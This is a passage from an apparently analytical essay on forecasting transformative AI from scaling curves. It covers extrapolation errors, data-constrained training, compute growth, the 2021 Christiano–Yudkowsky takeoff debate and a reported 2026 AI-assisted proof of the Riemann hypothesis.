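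The uncertainty about human judges has an even larger effect. Epoch AI took its values for s from an internal poll whose 85th percentile was 290. Using 290 instead of 53 cuts the required compute by a factor of about 60,000. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring s by timing how quickly trained people can identify machine-written text, which would narrow the range considerably.

Nobody could recognise this threshold from a model's loss alone. The original and corrected fits differ by 0.13 in their estimates of the floor, about 30 times D. To use a loss value as a threshold, forecasters would need to know the floor to within a few thousandths and measure loss on text that exercises the relevant skills, such as scientific papers. The fits above come from general text. Any two architectures with that loss would also need to have similar abilities, including after reinforcement learning and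 with the same budget for answering. The SMELT results and the differences between reinforcement-learning recipes are evidence against this last condition.

Epoch AI adjusted its compute estimates downwards because the method gives an upper bound, then combined them with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a 57% chance by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI presented these figures as an illustration, not as its overall view. Because the median date was 2029, the absence of transformative AI by late 2026 is only weak evidence against the model.

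The assumption that models become capable by imitating people now looks weaker. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not a person would have written it, so a model can get better at science while its writing becomes easier to identify as a model's. Better text prediction no longer makes models more human-like either. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as models have improved at predicting the next word, they have become less useful for explaining how people read, because they now predict words much better than human readers do. The direct approach could still give a correct upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, but the actual requirement may be far lower.

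## How far can a difference between curves be extrapolated?

Comparisons between architectures stop well short of the compute used to train the largest models. The widest comparison, between xLSTM and the transformer, ended at 8.5 × 10^22 operations, and SMELT's ended at 2.2 × 10^21. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, which is about 6,000 times the xLSTM endpoint and 230,000 times the SMELT endpoint. A forecaster has to extend both architectures' curves across that gap and beyond the largest known run.

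### Small errors in the slope and the floor

Suppose two curves meet at 10^18 operations. The old architecture has an exponent of 0.150 and the new one 0.160, each uncertain by 0.005, which is slightly more precise than the corrected fit to the Chinchilla runs. By the gain formula, the compute-equivalent gain at 10^27 operations is (10^9)^(1 − 0.150/0.160), or about 3.7. Within the uncertainty, the result could range from no gain, if both exponents are 0.155, to a gain of about 12, if they are 0.145 and 0.165.

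| Compute | Lowest gain | Central gain | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10^24 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| 10^27 | 1 | 3.7 | 12 |
| 10^30 | 1 | 5.6 | 28 |

If the 0.005 is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the 95% range at 10^27 is wider, from 0.6 to 21, and the new architecture has about an 8% chance of being worse. Training both architectures on identical text should narrow this range, because some of the errors will be the same for both and partly cancel.

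An error in the crossover matters much less. If the curves meet at 10^17 or 10^19, the gain at 10^27 changes by only about 15%. A researcher with spare compute should therefore use it to widen the measured range, which improves the slope estimates, rather than to locate the crossover more precisely.

An error in the floor can distort the estimated gain more. Suppose both curves have a floor of 1.8 and a loss of 3.4 where they meet. At 10^27 operations, the reducible loss is 0.071 for the old architecture and 0.058 for the new one, so the 3.7-fold gain comes from a difference in loss of only 0.013. If the new architecture's floor is really 0.01 higher than the old one's, the gain falls to 1.4-fold, and if it is 0.01 lower, the gain rises to 8.3-fold.

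If both architectures share a floor, an error in its value has fairly little effect on the predicted gain. Suppose a researcher fits runs from 10^18 to 10^21 operations with a shared floor that is 0.1 too low or too high. The old architecture's fitted exponent ranges from 0.135 to 0.169, but the predicted gain at 10^27 operations ranges only from 3.4 to 4.1. This is a good practical reason to give both curves the same floor, even when its exact value is unknown.

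### Breaks in the curve

These calculations assume that each curve keeps its slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1·f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of error, x is the compute or data, and a is the floor. The slope is c0 well below x = d, where the bracket is close to 1, and c0 + c1 well above it. The value of f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds another bracket.

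In the worked example, if the new architecture's exponent drops back to 0.150 at 10^21 operations, its gain stays at about 1.6 from then on, however much compute developers add. Runs below 10^21 operations would look the same whether or not the steeper slope continued.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues tested the broken power law by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. It gave the best predictions on 69% of image-classification tasks, against 14% for the next-best formula, and on 75% of language tasks, against 10%. But the improvement was small for ordinary language-model loss. On five such curves, a simple power law with a floor predicted the loss to within 0.2%, and the broken power law was the best formula on only three of them.

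*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several quantities that vary at once, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula gave the best predictions on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks, but there were only nine language tasks, and three of the five rival formulas were cut-down versions of the new one. Still, its error in predicting the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard formula. For a recurrent language model, the errors were 0.5% and 3.1%.

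These are good results, but the two architectures in the worked example differ by only 0.7% in total loss at 10^27. An error of 0.4% in one curve would be about half of that difference.

Neither formula can predict a sharp break from runs far away from it. The 2022 experiments included a transformer learning to add four-digit numbers, whose error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even on a simulated curve with no noise, they needed runs with at least 415. The 2026 formula also needs some runs close to each break. A flexible formula can therefore describe a break once it has started, but it can't rule out one at a hundred times the compute of the largest run.

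Fitting a single best curve also doesn't measure how wrong that curve might be. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) makes this objection to most existing methods, including the 2022 formula.

### The best of many designs

Researchers try many architectures, and the ones that get attention are those that did best in small experiments, some of them partly by luck.

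Suppose researchers test 20 new designs whose true exponents are all 0.150, the same as the old architecture's, and measure each exponent with a standard error of 0.005. The highest measured exponent will be about 0.159 on average. Extrapolating from it to 10^27 operations gives a predicted gain of 3.4, although there is no real gain. With 100 designs, the highest measured exponent will be about 0.163 and the predicted gain about five. The result in the worked example is therefore roughly what we would expect from the luckiest of 20 equally good designs.

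Even if the designs differ, a forecaster should discount the result of the design that measured best. Suppose true exponents are spread around 0.150 with a standard deviation of 0.005, as large as the measurement error. If a design's measured exponent is 0.160, the best guess for its true exponent is then 0.155, and its gain at 10^27 is about two. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the best guess is 0.151 and the gain is 1.2. The smaller spread seems more realistic for language models, since most comparisons so far have found little or no difference in slope.

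Cases where a small-scale advantage disappeared at larger scale are easy to find, but it is hard to show that selection was the cause. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues write that the methods that perform best at small scale are often no longer the best at larger scales, and cite a 2021 comparison of image models. The optimiser Muon's lead also shrinks with scale, though uneven tuning may explain this.

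Advantages can also shrink when developers combine improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured a modern transformer as 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, although multiplying the gains from the individual changes gave a prediction of 21.7 times. A new design's advantage over a plain baseline may similarly shrink in a model that already includes other improvements.

Choosing designs at small scale can also lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting a design that would have won later. One of the looped models in *Loop the Loopies!* took the lead only after 1.2 trillion training tokens. The best protection against both mistakes is to write down predictions for several designs, including some that did poorly, and then train larger versions, because luck in the small runs can't affect the larger ones.

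### When the text runs out

Most scaling curves come from models trained on each piece of text once. But compute is growing faster than the supply of text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one projection that developers will use up all public human-written text by 2028. After that, they would have to train models for several passes, called epochs, over the same text.

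Diffusion language models are the best-studied example of how this can change a ranking. An ordinary, autoregressive language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Both kinds usually have nearly the same transformer architecture, so this is mainly a comparison of training methods, but it poses the same problem for forecasters.

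Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute to match autoregressive models when the training text isn't repeated. To test repeated text, they trained 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens, and the model size and compute best suited to a single epoch, the autoregressive model had a much lower loss than the diffusion model (7.07 against 10.65). But with more epochs, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55, after 500 epochs, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71, after 50.

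They explain this with a formula for the value of repeated text. If a dataset has U different tokens and the model sees each one n times, this is worth as much as

D' = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(n−1)/R))

fresh tokens. The constant R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. They estimated it at about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. A hundred epochs are then worth about 31 fresh datasets to an autoregressive model and 91 to a diffusion model.

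Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones grows as U^2.174, where U is the amount of unique text, so ten times the text raises it by a factor of about 150. Their formula puts the crossover at about 5 × 10^19 operations for 100 million tokens. For five trillion tokens, it would be at about 8 × 10^29, which is 1,600 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The second figure extends the formula to 50,000 times as much text as the largest dataset they fitted it to, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor.

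Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar pattern in models with a billion parameters. They kept the total at 96 billion training tokens and varied how many were unique. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion. With much more unique text, the crossover moved beyond the end of their runs. It came earlier with larger models and slightly later with better text. But they compared the two kinds of model at the same number of training tokens, and diffusion takes substantially more compute.

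Later experiments suggest that much of this advantage came from a poorly tuned baseline. Both teams had used a common default for weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages it from memorising its training text. A setting that is fine for one epoch is too weak for a hundred. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and stronger weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

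| Model | Default weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the diffusion and autoregressive models are about level, because the figure for diffusion is only an upper bound on its true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports an even clearer result from training for 120 epochs on three billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1 on six benchmarks, against 46.8 for a plain autoregressive model. But the autoregressive model reached 51.3 with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal values during training.

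Ni and colleagues expected their shared settings to favour autoregressive models, because researchers had spent years tuning the settings for them, but that tuning was for fresh text. A well-tuned baseline can become weak when the training conditions change, and a forecaster might then mistake the effect of bad settings for a crossover.

Training on repeated text also changes what a forecaster should measure. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares methods by the loss they would approach with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With proper tuning, the loss kept falling as a power law in model size. Averaging the predictions of several models (ensembling) lowered the limit further. Even with infinite compute, the baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of methods.

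Vegesna, Baron and colleagues have extended this idea to enormous models. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026), they summarise a scaling law for models that see U different tokens n times each:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(nU)^β + P·(n − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ − (gain from ensembling)

The first three terms are Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The fourth is a penalty for memorising, which grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model. For five trillion tokens, the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with 250 billion parameters. With 10^29 operations of compute, the new law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters, spread over an ensemble. Vegesna and colleagues found that their training settings gave a loss within 0.01 of the best at 16 times the compute they had fitted. But some of their fits used only 50 million tokens, so applying the law to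 five trillion is a very long extrapolation.

If these results are right, ordinary transformers can keep improving on a fixed amount of text for much longer than older training recipes suggested, and a rival architecture would have to beat that improved curve. The slope of the rival's curve may also change when the text runs out. If its curve is steeper because it learns more from extra text, its lead will stop growing at that point. If it benefits more from extra parameters or from repetition, its lead could start to grow faster.

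### From a gain to a date

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 3.7-fold gain in the worked example equals about ten months of compute growth, and the 12-fold gain equals about 19 months.

There are several reasons to expect slower growth:

- Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would become about 3.6-fold.
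- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.
- The leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years, and will then have little room left to outgrow the rest.

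Once that happens, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling spending on chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. If spending stayed flat, the computing power developers could buy would still grow about 1.5-fold a year, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance.

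| Yearly growth in training compute | Value of a 3.7-fold gain | Value of a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10 months | 19 months |
| 3.6-fold | 12 months | 2 years |
| 2.5-fold | 17 months | 2.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.2 years | 6.2 years |

The lowest estimate in the worked example is no gain, which would not move the date at any growth rate. The date is also much less certain than these differences. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the framing of a survey question can shift experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the technology is defined the same way.

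### Algorithmic progress in timeline models

Many forecasts multiply compute by algorithmic progress to get effective compute, the amount of compute that older algorithms would need to get the same result. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known early example. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit.

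Compute-based models now give central estimates in the 2030s for the arrival of AI that can do most economically valuable work, according to Sarma and colleagues. Some recent models no longer assume that algorithms improve at a fixed rate. In the AI Futures Project's model from late 2025, for example, progress depends on research effort, which includes the compute available for experiments.

A scale-dependent gain also links algorithmic progress to compute more directly, because the gain grows with compute even if nobody invents anything. When compute grows by a factor of g each year, a steeper slope appears as algorithmic progress by a factor of g^(a2/a1 − 1) a year, where a1 and a2 are the old and new exponents. With the worked example's exponents and fivefold annual growth in compute, this apparent progress is about 11% a year, and it would be zero if compute stopped growing.

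*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that algorithms may seem to improve at a regular rate more because compute grows steadily than because inventions arrive steadily. In its example, compute grew 4.1-fold a year and the gain over LSTMs grew by 63% a year. If that relation held at other growth rates, slower growth in compute would slow the measured progress in algorithms.

The table shows how long effective compute, measured against the LSTM, would take to grow a millionfold. One forecast keeps algorithmic progress at 63% a year, and the other ties it to compute.

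| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithmic progress if tied to compute | Years with progress fixed at 63% | Years with progress tied to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 63% a year | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 37% a year | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| 1.5-fold | 15% a year | 15.5 | 25 |

The two forecasts agree as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, so it is hard to tell them apart from historical data. They differ by more than a year if growth slows to 2.5-fold, and by about a decade if it slows to 1.5-fold. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow but leaves algorithmic progress unchanged may therefore predict transformative AI too early.

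The last column is an extreme case, because it assumes that all measured progress comes from scaling up one old invention. Researchers also find improvements that work equally well at every scale, and these would continue, though probably more slowly if there were less compute for experiments. Training compute for the largest language models grew quickly throughout the years these estimates cover, so the estimates don't show how algorithms progress when compute grows slowly.

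## Would a steeper curve appear early enough to be a warning?

A steeper curve is a useful warning only if someone can measure it long before anyone trains a transformative model with the new architecture. The amount of warning depends on how large a gain one idea can bring and how much compute is already available when someone has the idea. The fullest argument about these two factors took place in September 2021.

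### The 2021 debate

The debate began with an essay in which Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff. He defined this as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already be changing the world.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that weaker precursors will exist but denies that they have to be useful or get anyone's attention. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. On this view, loss could fall smoothly with scale while the practical effects arrive all at once.

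Ajeya Cotra and the researcher Carl Shulman joined the discussion later that month. Yudkowsky said that the trend for any one technique often breaks down, while trends across many techniques occasionally bend upwards when an idea as important as the transformer appears. He thought developers would need at least one more large insight, and perhaps two to four, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of human intellectual work. He didn't expect them to get there by adding more layers to existing models.

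Christiano expected the gains from single ideas to shrink as a field grows. A small team can find a huge improvement when few people have worked on a problem, but this gets harder once thousands of well-funded researchers are looking. He guessed that the largest gain to expect in machine translation was already below tenfold, and that for transformative tasks it would be below twofold by the time AI could do them. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea that helped even as much as quadrupling the compute.

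If training compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold gain equals about ten months of growth and a twofold gain about five. So if Christiano is right, no single architecture will make a forecaster who extends the existing trend far wrong. He admitted that the transformer was evidence against his view, although the 10-fold to 100-fold gain in translation he had in mind has not held up well.

Yudkowsky thinks techniques saturate, so he expects a point where the old method can't match a new result even with ten times the compute. Forecasters might then see the old curve flatten and push their dates back shortly before the new idea arrives. He also suggested that a big idea might look only slightly better at first, then become a fourfold or tenfold improvement a couple of years later, after others had refined it. If so, the transformer's slope would have been a better guide than its first results,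 because nearly all of its improvement over the LSTM's slope was there from the start.

Shulman's objection was about timing. In his view, technology has usually advanced through many contributions, with few enormous jumps. A forecast in which AGI arrives through an unprecedented jump needs a second rare event at just the right moment, so it should be given a much lower probability. For example, if an idea as large as the transformer comes along once every 20 years on average, the chance of one in the last two years before AGI is about 10%.

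But this calculation assumes the two events are independent. If AGI requires another large insight, it can only come after that insight, so a jump just before AGI would not be a coincidence. The size of Shulman's penalty therefore depends on whether existing methods could reach AGI by steady improvement, which was the main thing they disagreed about.

Cotra tried to turn the disagreement into a bet on how many of a chosen set of performance measures would break upwards from their trend with model size within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on terms, partly because he also expects trends that people can benchmark to continue, at least for the next step. Loss on text is about as easy to benchmark as anything in AI, so even he might not expect the break to appear there.

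### How much compute is waiting?

Christiano had also said that the switch from LSTMs to transformers was too small to be the kind of jump he was ruling out. Gwern objected in the comments that LSTMs had a worse scaling exponent and seemed to scale poorly beyond about 100 million parameters. He applied the exponents from Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments to a 36,400-fold increase in compute, roughly the gap between those experiments and GPT-3, and got only a 6.4-fold advantage for the transformer. Gwern thought this was an underestimate, because the speech models were already so close to the loss floor that they had little room to show a difference.

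Gwern argued that in a world without transformers, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a large recurrent model, seen little improvement, and stopped. Christiano replied that nobody can observe that world. Researchers were already combining LSTMs with attention, so they might have found another way to scale up.

He also gave a condition for a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly. A better method won't cause one if the old method stalls at about the scale researchers already use. It could cause one if the old method stalls at 10^25 operations while researchers have enough compute for 10^30, and the new method brings a gain of more than tenfold.

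We can estimate the warning time from these numbers. Suppose that small runs have just shown the new architecture's curve to be steeper, that transformative AI takes 10^30 operations with it, and that preparing and running the final training takes nine months. If the largest possible run today is 10^25 operations, developers first need 100,000 times as much compute. If the largest possible run grows g-fold a year, reaching that level takes log(100,000)/log(g) years, and the final training adds nine months. If developers can already run 10^30 operations, the warning time is only the nine months.

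| Further growth in compute needed | Warning at 5-fold growth a year | Warning at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 100,000-fold | 7.9 years | 13.3 years |

The new curve could be the same in every row, and someone who measured it perfectly could still have anywhere from nine months to 13 years of warning, depending on how much compute developers had already built. Even nine months may be an overestimate, because a developer could start preparing the large run as soon as the first small ones looked promising. If a convincing comparison took another six months, only three months of warning would be left.

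Christiano's view fits the lower rows better, since he expects researchers to find useful ideas soon after they have the compute to use them. Yudkowsky's warnings about precursors fit the top row. The debate also covered an intermediate case in which developers use only a small part of the compute they could buy, then spend much more after seeing a modest improvement.

Something like that happened with the transformer. The larger translation model of 2017 took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 three years later. That nearly 14,000-fold increase would have taken about six years at fivefold annual growth. Christiano thought such a rapid increase unlikely close to transformative AI, because developers would already have done most of the scaling they could afford. This is probably right, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because the compute they had already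 built would be available to whoever has the next idea.

Christiano's condition for a hard takeoff doesn't currently seem to hold. Developers have scaled transformers to about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the stalling point in his example, and the models have kept improving. So there probably isn't a large amount of compute going unused because transformers can't use it. But there could still be a method that does far more with the same compute.

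### A new paradigm that needs little compute

In 2025, Steven Byrnes argued that such a method exists, because the human brain uses one. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. Nobody understands this algorithm yet, but he expects someone to work it out, probably in 5 to 25 years. He doesn't expect language models to ever reach superintelligence.

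Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to do things that language models can't, such as founding and running a large company, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22. Developers have already trained models with 25,000 times that much compute. The largest budget in Beck and colleagues' comparison of xLSTM with the transformer was more than four times 2 × 10^22 operations. A training run that researchers would normally treat as one more point on a scaling curve could therefore produce the transformative system.

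Byrnes estimates that a brain-like system would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in no time. He puts the research needed for this step at up to 30 person-years, compared with millions in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario. He expects the step to be short because a brain-like system couldn't get useful abilities early by imitating human text, as language models do. It would have to build up its understanding from scratch, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, so most of the difficult research would be over by the time it could do impressive work that language models can't.

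If Byrnes is right, comparing loss curves would be nearly useless as a warning. He cites the chart of LSTMs and transformers that Gwern used, but as evidence that performance could depend on compute in a completely different way for a different kind of learning algorithm. An early brain-like system might predict text badly, so a forecaster who compared its loss with a transformer's would probably dismiss it.

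Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that weaker versions would come first and that developers could combine them with language models. He expects people to find a way to use imitation in the new paradigm too, since it helps language models so much. He also expects the first useful versions to be inefficient, so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone with a much larger cluster would have trained a system that could automate big parts of AI research.

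Suppose the first working version needs 1,000 times as much compute as Byrnes expects the mature one to need. That is 2 × 10^25 operations, about as much as GPT-4, so a leading developer could afford it immediately. Improving its efficiency a thousandfold would take 6.6 years if the compute needed halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. At the 16-fold to 60-fold yearly improvement that MIRI estimated for recent years, it would take 1.7 to 2.5 years. Greenblatt's argument therefore implies a reasonable amount of warning before superintelligence becomes cheap, but not necessarily before a large developer builds the first transformative system.

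He also estimated from the history of Go programs that getting from a skilled human level to far beyond the best humans takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. At fivefold annual growth, a developer already at the limit of its compute would need two to three and a half years to make that increase. But if the skilled-human version needed as little compute as Byrnes expects, a developer could increase its compute 300-fold straight away.

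Another reply was that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. This suggests that partial versions would work too. One objection is that people copying the finished algorithm don't have to add its parts in the order they evolved. Similarly, if someone copies a modern steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until the last piece is in place.

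I find no decisive argument on either side.

 

Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a small team would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks on fewer than 32 leading chips. He estimated about a 10% chance of a sudden advance, before AI can fully automate AI research, worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute. Byrnes considers such an advance much more likely, but even 10% is high enough that a forecaster should plan for it.

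### When the curve gives no warning

Nobody can measure the scaling curve of an architecture that hasn't been invented, which is the most basic limit on using these curves as a warning. Before June 2017, a researcher could have measured the LSTM's slope precisely without learning that the transformer was coming. A flattening curve might suggest that the field needs a new idea, but it can't show whether one will arrive next year or in 20 years. Until one does, a forecaster has to rely on how often such ideas have appeared in the past.

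A developer may also scale up immediately, without waiting for new data centres. Greenblatt notes that the compute for a large run could come from those built for language models. Outsiders would have even less warning if the developer kept its curves secret.

The gain might also come from the training method instead of the architecture, as it did with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The pretraining curve wouldn't show such a gain. Developers can add a new training method to an existing model, which takes much less time than training one from scratch.

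False alarms are a problem too, because people won't act quickly on a warning that is usually wrong. In 2025, a network called the hierarchical reasoning model scored well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples. One writer thought there was about a 75% chance that a model from this line of research would match GPT-4 by February 2026 with at most a tenth of the parameters. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle competition, then found that an ordinary transformer did about as well in place of the new architecture. That check took only weeks, but checking a claim about slopes at large scale would take longer.

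### Whose prediction has done better?

Measured gains from new architectures since 2021 have mostly been as small as Christiano expected. SMELT's looped model had a compute-equivalent gain of at most 1.22, and Olmo Hybrid reduced the training tokens needed by at most a factor of 1.9. Some estimates of the gain from mixtures of experts are far above four, but that idea is older than the debate, and Christiano had already said its effect was too small to count.

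Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the best candidate for an exception. It produced a large improvement for a small share of the training compute, and extra pretraining may not be a practical substitute on some problems at any scale. But it's hard to say whether it counts as one idea worth more than a factor of four, because researchers had used reinforcement learning on language models for years, and its success on reasoning depended on better base models and many smaller improvements.

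The lack of another transformer-sized jump in architecture is only modest evidence for Christiano, because Yudkowsky's view allows such jumps without requiring one in any particular year. Suppose, using invented rates, that the chance of a jump each year is 15% on Yudkowsky's view and 3% on Christiano's. Five years without a jump would then have a probability of 44% on Yudkowsky's view and 86% on Christiano's, which shifts the odds towards Christiano by a factor of about two. The yearly rates would have to be much further apart for the evidence to be strong.

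Greenblatt suggests that the huge investment in AI favors a gradual takeoff over a sudden one by a similar factor of two. If takeoff is gradual, we should expect heavy spending on AI before it becomes transformative, while a sudden takeoff is compatible with almost any level of spending. In 2021, Yudkowsky likewise said that spending more than $50 billion on a single model would start to feel a little more like the world Christiano described.

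### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

The debaters also discussed a more unusual sign, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Yudkowsky suggested that such a proof, if it came before AI had much effect on economic growth, might fit his view better than Christiano's. A proof would be a great intellectual achievement with little immediate economic value.

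Christiano gave a one-third chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky, who expects AI to end the world, put the chance of a proof before then at about 40% if the end was around five years away and 65% if it was further off. He also worried that the problem might suit existing techniques unusually well, even if they were still far from AGI. Christiano later said that a proof wouldn't be that surprising, because 7% growth would come fairly late, leaving plenty of time for a proof first.

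On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs. World output has typically grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, so the proof almost certainly came before sustained growth of 7% a year.

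The proof wasn't fully automated. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he says that he set the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler problem and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. If the proof counts anyway, the debaters' own probabilities imply only a small update. Yudkowsky's 40% to 65% is 1.2 to 2 times Christiano's one third, and they weren't estimating exactly the same thing. That shift towards Yudkowsky is no larger than the shift towards Christiano from five years without a new transformer.

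Yudkowsky now gives the proof much more weight. Mowshowitz quotes him calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and arguing that the same methods should work on anything that can be tested, including AI research. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that the proof points to short timelines but finds the order of events reassuring, because superhuman research ability came before broad autonomy in the real world. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2021, and a mathematical proof can't show whether the ability extends further.

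It also can't settle whether a new architecture will bring a sudden jump. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes the proof as the result of patiently prompting an unreleased model. The proof doesn't reveal that model's architecture or scaling curve. Either a steady improvement in an ordinary transformer or a new idea could have been enough to cross the threshold.

The proof is better evidence of how much warning people get from visible precursors. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 6 October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI result from that day and ends with the proof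 on 16 November, 41 days later.

Few forecasters recognised how close the proof was. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on the site Metaculus put it in the 2040s in July and in 2035 just before the announcement, although some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem, a group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. Days before the announcement, most forecasts were still off by years, even though the precursors were public and the trend in AI mathematics was steep.

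## Who could see such a signal, and what else would they watch?

The developers with the most compute would probably see a steeper curve first, and they have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Outsiders can measure the scaling curve of any published architecture, but not of one they don't know about.

Outsiders also have much less compute. A developer that spent 1% of Grok 4's training compute on one architecture comparison would use about 17 times as much as Beck and colleagues used for all their xLSTM and transformer runs. It could measure the slopes of scaling curves at compute budgets where outsiders have to extrapolate.

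Companies publish some comparisons. *SMELT*, for example, which researchers at ByteDance helped write, found only a small gain. But a company loses less by publishing a small gain than by publishing an architecture with a steep curve, which its competitors could copy. The public record would therefore contain mostly small gains even if someone had found a large one, so it is weaker evidence that the transformer has no successor yet. A large hidden gain should eventually show up as models that are unusually good for their price, but by then the company would already have trained those models at scale.

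### What the laboratories disclose

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes the Gemini 2.5 models as sparse mixtures of experts and attributes part of their improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro to changes in architecture. It does not report how much compute the older design would have needed to match their performance.

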